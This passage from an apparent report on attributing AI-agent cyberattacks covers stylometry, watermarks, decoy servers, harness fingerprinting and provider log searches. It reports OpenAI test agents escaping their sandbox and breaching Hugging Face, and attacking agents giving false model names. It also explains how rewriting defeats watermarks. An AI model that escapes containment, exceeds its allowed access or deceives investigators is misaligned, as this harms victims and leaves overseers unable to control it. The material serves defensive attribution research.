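| | Each model is only a set of possible outputs | Each model also gives its outputs probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Finite number of candidates | Yes | No |
| Infinite number of candidates | No | No |

Suppose there are infinitely many candidate models, and every output is a row of the letter x. Model 1 can write one x, model 2 can write up to two, and so on, while one further model can write a row of any length. If the longest row so far has 50 letters, model 50 and the unlimited model both fit. An investigator who always picks the most limited model that fits will never settle on the unlimited one. An investigator who picks the unlimited model may be wrong, and no later output would reveal the mistake. Cebrian and colleagues argue that fine-tuning, which is further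 training on chosen data, creates a similar series of ever-narrower models. The comparison is a stretch, because a fine-tuned model can normally still write far more than the examples in its training data.

The problem disappears when the list of candidates is finite and no probabilities are involved. For each model, there is a finite set of outputs that rules out every candidate with a smaller range, so the investigator only has to wait for those outputs to appear.

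Cebrian and colleagues' new result concerns a finite list of probabilistic models. They define two models that can both write a row of x's of any length. The first produces a row of odd length half the time, and the second does so five-sixths of the time. An adversary can present the rows in order of length (x, xx, xxx and so on). Both models can produce this sequence, so nobody can tell from it which one did. They think large language models are similar, since with the right prompt, one model can write almost anything that another can.

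The proof depends on the adversary controlling the order of the outputs, which hides how often each model produces each one. If the investigator gets random samples, the two models are easy to tell apart. An odd row is 5/3 times as probable under the second model, and an even row is 3 times as probable under the first. If 20 random outputs include 10 odd rows and 10 even rows, the likelihood ratio in favor of the first model is (3 ÷ 5/3)^10 = 1.8^10, or about 357.

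Cebrian and colleagues concede that random samples could reveal such differences. But they also call their setting the most favorable one for defenders, since the data are unlimited, and conclude that attribution will surely fail in practice if it fails there. This doesn't follow, because although unlimited data help, the setting also removes the frequencies that stylometry mostly uses. The theorem rules out a method guaranteed to find the right model from any selection of its outputs, but not strong probabilistic evidence, so it is consistent with the 97 percent accuracy that Sun and colleagues measured.

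Evidence from a real attack is somewhere between a random sample of a model's output and a sample chosen to mislead investigators. Attackers choose the prompts, throw away some outputs and edit others, but most probably aren't trying to imitate another model's statistics.

The paper also argues that there are too many candidate models. In January 2025 its data contained 359 language models and 112 datasets. If people could fine-tune each open model on any one of the datasets, there would be more than 30,000 possible models, and the number was doubling about every six months. Allowing up to three datasets per model gives nearly 10 million. These are possible combinations, not existing models, and most would be irrelevant to a given attack. Fine-tuned models would also often write much like the model they came from, so an investigator might still identify the family. Still, the count supports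 treating real cases as open-set.

### What weakens the signal in real cases

An attack may leave very little text. Sun and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the length of the sample and began to level off at around 256 tokens, or roughly 200 English words. Many phishing messages are shorter than that. Short programs can be even harder to attribute, because there may be only one obvious way to write them. Barkhordar and Thapa stripped the comments and type labels from solutions to simple Python tasks, and standardized the local names and formatting. For several pairs of models, 26 to 33 percent of the solutions were then identical, so no classifier could have told them apart. A defender can sometimes get an agent to write more during the attack, as Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) did in *Say Shibboleth*.

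Attackers also edit a model's output. They may delete comments, rename variables or paste the output into older code. The studies above used automatic tools to imitate some of these edits, but none measured the effect of a person reworking a program by hand or deliberately disguising its style. Bisztray and colleagues cite a 2019 study of human programmers in which deliberate edits misled two leading classifiers in 99 percent of attempts.

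Classifiers can often still identify the source model after paraphrasing or translation if they are trained on text rewritten the same way. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite replies from the five vendors' models, then trained a classifier on each kind of rewritten text. The classifiers were right 91.4 percent of the time on paraphrases, 91.8 percent on Chinese translations and 58.1 percent on summaries. To use this approach on translated text, an investigator would have to know or guess that the attacker had used a translator, and would ideally have samples from the same one. Barkhordar and Thapa also mention earlier work in which paraphrasing added the style of the model that did the rewriting. A classifier might then identify the model that rewrote the text last instead of the one that did most of the work.

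A prompt can also change a model's style. A coding agent's harness often adds its own instructions, such as how many comments to write, so samples from a bare API may differ from what the same model writes inside the agent. If there is evidence of which harness the attacker used, it would be better to collect samples through that harness.

The code studies used ordinary software, such as sorting exercises, web servers and programming puzzles, not malware. In a separate test in *AICD Bench*, classifiers trained to tell human code from AI code averaged 0.63 out of 1 on the kind of code they had trained on, but only 0.20 on research code and general software in the same programming languages. Scores could well drop similarly on attack code.

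Models that learn from each other's outputs can write alike. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one Llama and one Gemma model on the same ChatGPT dialogues, and a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5 to 59.8 percent, where guessing would give 50. They also fine-tuned two copies of a Qwen model, one on text by Llama and the other on text by Gemma, and a classifier told the copies apart 98.9 percent of the time. The style of a text may therefore point to the model that supplied the training data rather than the model that wrote it. Comparing the models' weights could help show that one derives from another, but investigators would need access to both sets of weights.

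New model versions make old samples less useful, and those samples can be impossible to replace. Barkhordar and Thapa ran their first experiments in March 2026, and when they returned in September to do more, Grok 4 Fast and another xAI model were no longer available through the API. An investigator who starts work six months after an attack may likewise be unable to collect new samples from the model the attacker used. Someone would have to keep a dated archive of each version's outputs, ideally including outputs from common attack-related tasks that the models are willing to do.

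### Watermarks

Stylometry relies on patterns in a model's output that nobody designed for identification. A *watermark* is a pattern that the provider adds on purpose, usually one too subtle for a reader to notice.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced a well-known watermarking method in 2023. A language model writes one token at a time, scoring every token in its vocabulary and then picking one, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be picked. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) explains that at each step, the watermark uses a pseudorandom procedure to put a fixed share of the vocabulary on a "green list" that depends on the preceding text, then adds a small bonus to the scores of the green tokens. The list looks random to anyone without the secret key, but someone with the key can reconstruct it for every position and count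 the green tokens in a text.

In ordinary text, the share of green tokens should be close to the share of the vocabulary on the list. The detector measures how far the count exceeds this:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, g is the number that are green, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens beyond what would be expected by chance, and the bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of random variation in the count.

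Suppose a phishing email has 400 tokens and a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each step. Ordinary text would have about 100 green tokens. The detector finds 160, so z = 60 / √(400 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 60 / 8.66, or about 6.9. If the provider's threshold is 4, this is a clear match.

If the attacker rewrites half of the email, the 200 original tokens still include about 80 green ones, but the 200 new tokens include only about 50, as ordinary text would. The count falls to 130 and z to about 3.5, which is below the threshold. The count would probably fall further in practice, since changing a token can also change the green list for the tokens after it. Even unedited text can fall below the threshold if it is short. If 20 of 50 tokens are green, the share is still 40 percent, but z is only about 2.4.

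The z-score is also an approximation. For the unedited email, it puts the chance of ordinary text reaching such a count at about 2 in a trillion, while an exact calculation gives about 30 in a trillion. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns that the approximation produces more false matches than expected and recommends an exact binomial test, which is valid if the system decides independently for each token whether it is green. The difference matters most when a provider scans millions of texts, because even a very low error rate can then produce many false matches.

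A larger bonus for green tokens makes the watermark harder to remove, but it also makes the writing worse, according to *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024). Code is especially difficult to watermark because there is often only one sensible next token, and forcing a different one could break the program. *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) adapts the method to mark only tokens where the model has a real choice. But Barkhordar and Thapa cite one study in which rewriting code without changing what it does weakened the detectors, and another in which heavier disguise made a common type of detector no more accurate than chance.

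In the green-list method, only someone with the key can run the detector. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) treats the green list as the secret key. A provider that shared the key would let others check texts, but would also help them remove the watermark or forge it in text the model never wrote. *An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) proposes a detector that outsiders can run without learning how to add the watermark. Without the key or such a detector, an investigator has to send the text to each provider that might have marked it and trust the answer.

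Google is the best-known provider to have used a text watermark in a product. In 2024 Google DeepMind described its system, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* and reported using it in the Gemini app. SynthID-Text works differently from a green list but also depends on a secret key. In 2025 Google announced a website for checking content for SynthID watermarks, at first for a limited group of testers. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had developed a text watermark but was still considering whether to release it. It said the watermark survived local paraphrasing but was less reliable after translation or rewriting by another model.

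A company that watermarks text in its chat app may not watermark the output of its API or coding tools, which many attackers use. Investigators would need to ask the provider whether it watermarked the specific product's output on the date in question. A match is much stronger evidence of the provider than a similar writing style, as long as the watermark key has stayed secret. It would not identify the account unless the provider used a separate watermark for each customer.

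## Identifying an attacking agent from its behaviour on the target

Many attacks leave no text or program to analyze, only entries in the victim's logs, such as requests to a web server or commands run on a compromised machine. If an AI agent carried out the attack, its model chose most of those actions and its harness executed them, and either may have left patterns that an investigator can recognize.

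The victim normally sees neither the prompts nor the model's replies. The victim also can't question the model, because the attacker's agent takes its instructions from the attacker. This rules out several methods that identify a model by giving it chosen prompts or tasks. LLMmap, which Pasquini and two co-authors published in 2025, sends eight queries to an application and uses a trained classifier to identify the model version from the replies. LIDAR, a 2026 method tested on 36 models, identifies the model behind a coding agent from how the agent solves specially designed tasks. In AgentTrace (2026), Zhao, Wu and Zhang told agents to copy ambiguous strings into a tool call, then identified the model from how it repaired the resulting errors. A company could use such methods to check which model a supplier is running.

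Pasquini and colleagues call the victim's position "blind" because the victim sees only the effects of the agent's tool calls, and "passive" because the victim can't query the model. But the victim decides what the agent finds on its systems. *Say Shibboleth*, their November 2026 paper, uses decoys to make the agent reveal more than it otherwise would.

### Decoys that ask for a name

A *honeypot* is a decoy system that looks worth attacking. Pasquini and colleagues built honeypot services that withhold something valuable until the agent has supplied identifying information. One of them uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools, and appears to hold passwords and keys for electrical substations. An attack on it goes like this:

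1. The agent tries to connect. The decoy refuses until the agent states which model it runs on, in the format a provider would use. The decoy never gives an example of a valid name, because agents would copy it.
2. If the agent sends a placeholder or a name that agents often make up, the decoy returns an error and repeats the requirement.
3. The agent asks for the keys. The decoy first requests three short texts: a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change.
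4. After accepting the last text, the decoy releases the fake keys.

The decoy's request for a name works largely because it looks like an ordinary part of the protocol. Pasquini and colleagues compared it with a *prompt injection*, an instruction hidden in the server's text that told the agent to report its model. Five models attacked each version three times. The agents gave their true name in 14 of 15 runs with the decoy, but in none of the 30 runs with two versions of the injection, which they recognized as an injection while they were still attacking.

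Even with the decoy, agents often gave several names. Across three decoys, 32 percent of runs included at least one false name, and 25 percent included both a true and a false one. Most of the false names belonged to older commercial models. Of the 15 models tested, 13 gave their name at least once as the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One agent running Grok 4.6 tried to connect 123 times under 69 names and spellings, and gave its true name only once. Nobody had told these agents to lie, so an investigator who only searches a server's logs for model names could easily blame the wrong company.

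To choose among the names an agent gives, Pasquini and colleagues discard any that have the wrong format, are placeholders or appear on a list of common false answers, then take the first one left. The first name an agent gave was right in 76 percent of runs, and this rule raised accuracy to 89 percent. However, the list includes Mistral Large from July 2024, an open-weight model that people can still run, so the rule would reject that name even if it was true.

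The names can also contain a clue about the provider. Some agents answer the decoy's request for the name "as your provider routes it" by putting "openrouter" in front, which refers to a relay for many companies' models. An investigator could ask that relay for its logs. But the study scored only whether agents named the right model, so it is unclear how often they report the route correctly.

### How much the writing adds

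If the agent gives no usable name, a classifier examines the texts the agent wrote for the decoy. It breaks each text into runs of two to five characters and gives more weight to runs that are rare across the collection. It then averages the results into a profile of the whole attack, compares this with a stored profile for each known model and picks the closest. Pasquini and colleagues also tried more complex classifiers, but they were no better on familiar models and worse on new ones.

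The method was tested on 15 models in three harnesses: Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and OpenCode. Claude Opus 5 also ran in Claude Code. Each run had one of seven goals, such as stealing data or getting in unnoticed. On average, the combined method identified the right model in 90 percent of runs.

| Evidence | MCP decoy | Decoy for messages between agents | Decoy for remote logins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared name only | 88% | 90% | 84% |
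| Writing only | 45% | 54% | No prose collected |
| Writing only, with a goal absent from the training data | 36% | 54% | No prose collected |
| Writing only, with a harness absent from the training data | 41% | 51% | No prose collected |
| Name, or writing if there is no valid name | 91% | 92% | Same as name only |

Most of the headline accuracy therefore comes from agents that gave their own name. Their writing added only two or three percentage points overall. It helped most with models that identified themselves less often, such as Tencent's Hy3, for which accuracy rose from 69 to 79 percent.

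The writing is still useful evidence. The classifier was 54 percent accurate, compared with about 7 percent for guessing among 15 models. If its errors were spread evenly over the other 14 models, it would give each wrong label about 3.3 percent of the time, and a match would have a likelihood ratio of about 16. The errors are probably uneven, though, and the classifier was much better on some models than on others. From writing alone, it recognized Grok 4.6 in 81 percent of runs but GLM-5.3 in only 21 percent.

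Pasquini and colleagues then told six models to hide their identity and give a false name. The agents gave the false name in 92 percent of these runs and their own in the other 8 percent. The combined method's accuracy fell to 8 percent, because it accepts a valid name even when the writing points to another model. The classifier's accuracy fell only slightly, from 81 percent without the instruction to 77 percent with it.

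The 77 percent figure is probably too optimistic for a new case. All of these runs had the same goal, and the classifier already had samples from every model, harness and goal involved. The instruction also required only a false name, not a different writing style.

Pasquini and colleagues suggest a defense: accepting the name an agent gives only if that model has a stored profile, and otherwise identifying the agent from its writing. This raised accuracy from 8 to 79 percent, but only because all three false names belonged to models without profiles. The defense would still accept the false name of a model that has one. Checking whether the agent's writing resembles that of the model it claims to be might work better, but the study did not test this.

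### Timeouts and masked passwords

The harness leaves different traces. Its rules set how long a command may run, how much output the model sees and whether passwords are hidden from it. The victim can't observe these rules directly, but can sometimes work them out from the agent's next request.

Pasquini and colleagues built another decoy for this purpose. It poses as a system that installs software on a group of machines, and its log appears to leak three credentials. Some harnesses mask credentials, replacing the middle with dots before the model reads them. The model then knows only the shortened form and may try to log in with it. The four harnesses they tested treat the three credentials differently:

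| Credential in the log | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password inside a web address | Whole | Masked | Whole | Whole |
| Access token in two parts | Masked | Whole | Whole | Whole |
| Access token in three parts | Masked | Masked | Whole | Whole |

If these four harnesses are the only candidates, an agent that logs in with the complete three-part token must be using OpenCode or Claude Code. An agent that sends a shortened two-part token is probably using Hermes Agent. Every harness leaves at least one credential intact, so the agent can always continue the attack.

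The decoy also waits 150 seconds before answering one of the agent's requests. The request looks like one that will return quickly, so the agent has little reason to set its own time limit, and the harness's default applies. Some harnesses stop the command after a set time, such as 30 seconds, which closes the connection to the decoy. Others leave the command running and let the model continue, so the decoy receives new requests while the old one is still open. Another test checks whether the harness runs several commands at once or one after another.

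These rules identified the right harness in 92 percent of runs. In 44 percent of runs, the evidence fit only one harness, and the identification was always correct. Another 47 percent depended on weaker signs, which the model can disturb, for example by running a command in the background. Three of the six errors came from such signs, and the other three came from sessions of four to six requests.

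Claude Code had the best result, at 96 percent, but Pasquini and colleagues tested it only with Claude Opus 5, so some of its apparent habits may come from the model. They took the expected behavior from the source code of about twenty harnesses, so the rules can sometimes identify a harness that has never attacked the decoy, but an update or a changed setting could make a rule wrong.

Identifying the harness helps link attacks, but it usually doesn't reveal which model the attacker used. According to *Artex* (Becker, 2026), an EU official said in November 2026 that attackers had targeted the European Commission with a class of tools that includes Artex. Artex is an open-source framework in which a team of AI agents plans and carries out attacks. Because the code is open, attackers can connect it to a model of their choice.

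### Shell commands and browsing habits

Decoys only help a victim who set them up before the attack, and they are less widely available than ordinary command logs. Some agents can also recognize them. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an attack agent called Rouxii correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97 percent of cases when its prompt described what to look for, and in 19 percent when it did not.

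Trace, a method that Ediga and Chattopadhyay published in 2026, identifies an agent's model family from the commands it types after getting into a machine. Pasquini and colleagues report that it was right in 98 percent of sessions. Ediga and Chattopadhyay recorded the commands on a honeypot, but the method could in principle work on a real server's logs because it doesn't need the agent to name itself or write any prose.

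The 98 percent is not directly comparable with Shibboleth's 90 percent. Trace had seven candidates, with only one model from each family, so it was never tested on telling two Claude or two DeepSeek models apart. Its training and test sessions all came from one scenario resembling a hacking competition. A different target would require different commands, and it is unclear how many of a model's habits would carry over. Trace also doesn't identify the harness.

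Agents that use websites through a browser also leave signs of their underlying model in their actions and timing. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, recorded both with a small script on web pages and used the records to tell 14 models apart. They assumed the website already knew that the visitor was an AI agent.

*FP-Agent* (2026) compared seven browsing agents with human users as they booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a specially built website. Technical details of the browser were of limited use when several agents shared them, but differences in typing, scrolling and mouse movement distinguished the agents from humans and from each other.

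These differences may come from the browsing software as well as the model. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded how each agent set up encrypted connections, what its web requests looked like and how it behaved on the page. They wanted to identify the agents' software, so they ran three open-source agents on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. They ran the agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on each company's own model, so those agents' fingerprints reflect both software and model. An investigator who recognized the Claude agent would have good reason to contact Anthropic, but recognizing Skyvern, one of the open-source agents, would reveal little about the model.

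All of these browsing studies used harmless tasks. An attacker's agent often sends requests directly from a command line, without a browser, so there is no typing or mouse movement to record.

### Attacks by models outside the panel

All of these accuracy figures depend on the panel, the set of models an investigator has samples from. Suppose a classifier is right 90 percent of the time for models in its panel and always has to name one of them. If 30 percent of real attacks use other models, 1,000 attacks would give these results:

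- 700 attacks use a model in the panel. The classifier names 630 correctly and 70 incorrectly.
- 300 attacks use some other model. The classifier gets all 300 wrong.

Only 630 of the 1,000 names are right, or 63 percent. If half of all attacks used other models, it would be 45 percent.

One solution is to let the classifier answer "unknown" when no stored profile is close enough. Suppose this removes 240 of the 300 attacks by other models and 40 of the 70 errors within the panel, but also 90 of the 630 correct answers. The classifier then names a model in 630 attacks and is right in 540 of them, or 86 percent. It makes far fewer false accusations but leaves 370 attacks unattributed. To set the threshold, investigators need to test on models left out of the classifier's training data. Lugoloobi and colleagues designed a test that leaves out each model in turn and checks whether the classifier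 flags it as unknown.

Pasquini and colleagues describe their writing classifier as open-set because they can add a new model without retraining it. But it always picks the nearest known model, so the calculation above applies. If 30 percent of attacks came from models outside the panel, only about 38 percent of its answers would be right, given its actual accuracy of 54 percent on the better of the two decoys.

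Declared names don't have this limit, since an agent can name a model that the investigator has never tested. In a small trial on the open internet, one of the decoys recorded an attacker that appeared to be DeepSeek-V4.1 in a harness made by DeepSeek, neither of which was in the study's panel. Nobody has independently confirmed the identification, but it shows the trade-off in the proposed defense against false names, which would have discarded the name DeepSeek-V4.1 because it had no stored profile and substituted whichever panel member wrote most similarly.

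The share of attacks that come from models outside the panel may be higher than 30 percent. The hacking groups that CrowdStrike described mostly used versions of Claude, including Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. The study's panel contains only one Claude model, Opus 5, partly because the most capable commercial models refused many of the attack tasks. The classifier might well label an attack by Opus 4.8 as Opus 5. That error would still lead investigators to the right developer, whereas confusing a Claude model with a Qwen model would lead them to the wrong one.

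### Speed as evidence of AI

Most victims have neither decoys nor trained classifiers, so they may have to judge from general impressions. The German web host Mittwald did this after a break-in in fall 2026. The attacker exploited a flaw in the MCP server that let customers connect AI assistants to their hosting accounts, and compromised 56 customer projects over eight days.

Mittwald's managing director, Robert Meyer, said the attacker appeared to have used AI tools, because the logs sometimes showed only seconds between steps that would take a person much longer. *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (Martin, 2026) reported that Mittwald gave no other evidence of AI. The company did not immediately respond when asked how it had distinguished AI from conventional scripts, which also speed up attacks.

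Speed is good evidence that a person didn't type every command, but much weaker evidence of AI, since attackers have used scripts for decades. Suppose steps seconds apart appear in 95 percent of attacks by AI agents and 60 percent of attacks by people with scripts. The likelihood ratio for AI over scripts would be about 1.6. The ratio for one AI model over another would be close to 1, unless someone had measured how the models' timing differs.

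The rest of the timeline suggests some human direction. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Mittwald* that the attacker first tested the flaw on 21 October, then spent several days acting like a normal customer, creating test accounts and trying simple attacks. On 27 October the attacker registered another account and exploited the flaw minutes later. That pattern would fit a person who prepared the attack and then ran a script, or one who gave the work to an agent.

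It would be more informative to know whether the fast steps depended on each other. A simple script follows a fixed sequence, but an agent can read an unexpected error and try something else within seconds. The security company Sophos recorded an agent trying to download Python with a standard Windows tool during a harmless task. Sophos's software blocked several attempts, and the agent tried a different Windows tool three seconds after one of the blocks. Sophos notes that switching methods used to distinguish an active attacker from a simple script, but that harmless AI agents now do it routinely. In an intrusion already known to be malicious, a quick and sensible change of method would favor an agent over a simple script. A script with several built-in alternatives could look much the same, so a response to something specific to the victim's system would be stronger evidence.

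Mittwald's logs may also contain better evidence. A program that connects to an MCP server normally sends a client name, which sometimes identified the harness in the Shibboleth tests. The client name is easy to fake, but it would still be a lead. Mittwald had promised a detailed report for the week of 9 November, and Cornelißen wrote on 13 November that it had not yet arrived.

### Imitating known hacking groups

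An attacker might also use an agent to make an attack look like another group's work. Analysts often attribute attacks to a group partly by its methods. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog, lists techniques that each known group has used, and an agent can easily follow such a list.

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a skilled and usually state-backed hacking group. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 instructions based on the catalog's entries for five such groups: APT28, APT29 and APT44 from Russia, APT41 from China, and Lazarus Group from North Korea. Claude imitated each group in attacks on a simulated company network and a simulated military network. The researchers ran each attack against two AI defenders, for a total of 20 experiments.

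The agents compromised the company network in all ten experiments, which gave them time to use many techniques. When they imitated APT29, 80 percent of these techniques appeared in that group's catalog entry. The share was 71 percent for APT28, 64 percent for APT41, 60 percent for APT44 and 55 percent for Lazarus. The military network was better segmented, and most attacks on it never got past the edge. These attacks used few techniques and looked generic.

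Balassone and colleagues write that the imitations are good enough for people to plausibly mistake them for the real groups, but also that the agents' footprints "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles". These conclusions are hard to reconcile, and the second seems closer to what they found. In all 20 attacks, the agents began by scanning the network, looking for services and guessing passwords. In eight of the ten attacks on the company network, they took over Velociraptor, a tool the defenders used to manage their machines. The groups' profiles did not include this behavior.

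The percentages are also weak evidence of whether an imitation would fool anyone. A technique that all five groups use counts as a match, even though it doesn't help tell them apart (its likelihood ratio between them is 1). Showing that an imitation of APT29 points to APT29 would require checking that it matches the other four entries less well, or asking analysts to name the group from the logs. The agents also left out targeted phishing, custom malware, encrypted control channels and the removal of forensic evidence, which can be some of the most distinctive parts of a real operation.

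A false trail of this kind might therefore mislead an analyst who mainly compares lists of techniques, but it would be less likely to mislead one who also expects to find the group's malware and servers. The risk would grow if agents learned to reproduce the malware and servers too. Analysts should probably already give less weight to techniques that anyone can copy from a public catalog.

The similarity between the five imitations could be useful for identifying the model. If Opus 4.6 tends to take over the defenders' management tool no matter which group it imitates, that habit might help investigators recognize it. But Opus 4.6 was the only attacking model, and the main experiments used a single harness. The tool also still had its preset passwords in many of the experiments, so other models or a competent human might have taken it over too. Testing this would require running several models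 against the same network.

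## Matching an attack to a provider's logs

A provider that still has its logs can search customers' sessions for traces of the attack, such as a stolen password or an unusual command that also appears in the victim's records. A good match can identify the model, the account and the time, so the provider doesn't have to guess the model from writing style or habits. But the provider has to know what to search for, and outsiders can rarely see the logs.

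### From indicators to an account

A search usually starts with indicators from the victim and goes roughly like this:

1. The victim sends the provider stolen credentials, file names, internal hostnames, the attacker's network addresses and any text the attacker left, with the time and time zone of each log entry.
2. The provider searches prompts, outputs and tool calls. Tool calls can be especially useful, because the results that the harness returns may include the victim's own file listings and error messages.
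3. The provider checks which accounts connected from the attacker's addresses. The address that attacked the victim may not be the one that contacted the provider, so a failure here means little.
4. The provider compares the times of the tool calls with the times in the victim's logs.
5. The provider estimates how likely such a match would be if the account had nothing to do with the attack.

The last step depends on how common the indicator is. Suppose a provider searches 2 million accounts for the domain name of a company that suffered a break-in. If 1 in 10,000 unrelated accounts mentioned that domain during the month, the search would return about 200 innocent accounts. A search for a long random access token from the company's private systems would probably return none. Combining weak indicators helps less than it might seem. If 1 in 500 accounts ran a certain scanning tool, and the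 two indicators were independent, about 0.4 innocent accounts would match both. The real number would be higher, because security testers often mention companies' domains and run scanners.

Timestamps can make a weak match much stronger. Say the victim's log has ten commands, and one customer's session contains a tool call within two seconds of each. An unrelated session with a tool call about every 40 seconds has about a 1 in 10 chance of matching any one command this closely. If the timings are independent, its chance of matching all ten is about 1 in 10 billion. A provider that compared 2 million such sessions would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding one that fits. But if the victim's clock was wrong and the provider had to try 100 corrections, that chance would rise to about 1 in 50.

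A genuine match can also come from a victim or security researcher who asked an AI model to explain the attacker's commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that, after an intrusion in July 2026, the company first tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and code. It then did the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware. The commercial providers' logs may therefore contain many traces of the attack in the victim's own account. The provider can usually recognize such cases because the requests come after the attack and the attack material appears in a prompt before it appears in any output.

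### Near-copies of a recovered text

Sometimes the victim has only a piece of text, such as a phishing email. The provider can search its stored outputs for an unusual sentence, but this fails if the attacker changed that sentence. Comparing short overlapping runs of words is more reliable.

A 200-word email contains 196 runs of five words. Changing one word affects at most five runs, so ten changes affect at most 50 and leave at least 146 intact. The similarity of the two versions is the number of runs they share, divided by the number of different runs that appear in either. If every run is different, this gives:

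J = 146 / (196 + 196 − 146) = 146 / 246 ≈ 0.59

Two unrelated emails would normally score close to zero.

Comparing the email with billions of stored outputs this way would be slow. A common shortcut, MinHash, assigns a pseudorandom number to every run of words and keeps only the lowest number for each text. The chance that two texts have the same lowest number equals J. Repeating this with 100 different sets of numbers gives each text a signature of 100 numbers. The signatures of the two versions of the email would match in about 59 positions. The provider can search the signatures quickly, then compare the full texts of the best candidates.

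Text matching won't work if the attacker translated the text or rewrote most of it. It can also produce false matches between texts based on the same template, such as two fake bank notices that both copy a genuine one. The provider can reduce false matches by ignoring passages that also appear on public web pages. It also needs to check the dates, because a text the model wrote an hour before someone published it is good evidence, but a user who pasted the text into a prompt the day after publication may only have wanted a translation.

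Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report published in September, includes some matches of this kind but does not describe the search method. Four accounts had used Claude to prepare material for Russian state media. Anthropic found a post by Sputnik Africa on X that exactly matched text from Claude, and a Telegram post with about 2,000 views from a network associated with Sputnik. The news agency RIA Novosti ran similar headlines with slight changes. Anthropic could not determine what share of these outlets' work had passed through Claude. Counting only exact matches would underestimate that share, since editors often change a draft before publishing it.

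### How OpenAI and Hugging Face linked their investigations

The Hugging Face intrusion is a well-documented case in which a victim's records were matched with an AI company's. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must exploit software flaws. During these tests, agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face without anyone having ordered the attack.

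Hugging Face had much more evidence than most victims. When it announced the intrusion on 16 July, it had a log of more than 17,000 events and had used AI tools to reconstruct a timeline and list the credentials the attacker had touched. Its later technical timeline covered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, recovered from the agent's own logs on a code sandbox, a service for running programs in isolation. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026).

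From this evidence, Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent had carried out the attack, and it thought the harness looked like one for security research. But it did not know which model the agent used, or even whether it was a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model with no restrictions.

OpenAI's technical report describes the other side of the investigation:

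| Date in July 2026 | What Hugging Face knew or did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Announced the attack; model unknown | No known connection |
| 17 | Heard from OpenAI as a customer | Asked whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | No known connection to OpenAI's models | Investigated an alert about its own research systems |
| 20 | Confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found; reported two more matches | Realized that its agents were probably responsible |
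| 21 | | Announced its models' involvement |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. OpenAI approached Hugging Face as a possible victim of the breach.

The alert on 19 July concerned unusual activity on Artifactory, a package server OpenAI hosted so that agents in its tests could install software. OpenAI traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but saw no connection to Hugging Face. Its investigators then found that agents in an earlier run had stored a file on an outside platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. That file led them to a single account where the agents had kept stolen credentials and attack tools.

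On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the account's files and contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. It reported that its investigation had found the Organization 1 account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

These three matches were much more informative than the 17,000 events. Many capable models could have carried out thousands of fast, automated actions, so that behavior does little to distinguish between them (the likelihood ratio is near 1). A credential is usually a long random string, so two separate investigations would be very unlikely to find the same one by chance.

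Still, each match on its own might have had another explanation. OpenAI's agents had found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, where someone else could also have found them. The password or key for the Organization 1 account had also leaked publicly. These two matches are not independent, because OpenAI found the Hugging Face credentials in that account, and another attacker with access to it could have used both the account and the credentials.

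The hostname is harder to explain this way, because it belonged to a server that OpenAI ran for its own research. An attacker who had only the leaked credentials would have had little reason to use it. Someone who had also broken into OpenAI might have used it, but OpenAI's records of the test runs showed its own agents carrying out the attack. The dates also match, since the agents used the Organization 1 account from 9 to 13 July, the same days Hugging Face's reconstruction covers.

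OpenAI's logs also contained a possible false match. In May, agents in an unrelated training run used exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository on the site. A search for any activity involving Hugging Face would have found this too, but OpenAI has no evidence that it was connected to the July attack.

The three matches identified the company, but OpenAI needed its own run records to identify the models. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards, had a smaller part. One GPT-5.6 agent ran code on a Hugging Face server by repeating an exploit that another agent had developed, and others read or copied small amounts of private data. Telling the two models apart using only Hugging Face's logs would have been very hard, because agents shared credentials and techniques through a message board they had improvised on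 the Artifactory server.

OpenAI could read these records freely because they came from its own tests. No customer's privacy was at stake, and it did not need a court order or a customer's permission. It also ran the environment the agents worked in, so it could examine network and server records that a provider would not normally have for a customer's agent. If a customer carried out the attack, a similar search could be slower and might find much less.

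OpenAI had the relevant records for a week before it connected them to the attack. Hugging Face's announcement did not include any credentials, hostnames or account names that other companies could search for. The alert that started OpenAI's investigation was about new activity on its own systems, so if its agents had not misbehaved after 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find the match.

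### Outside checks of OpenAI's account

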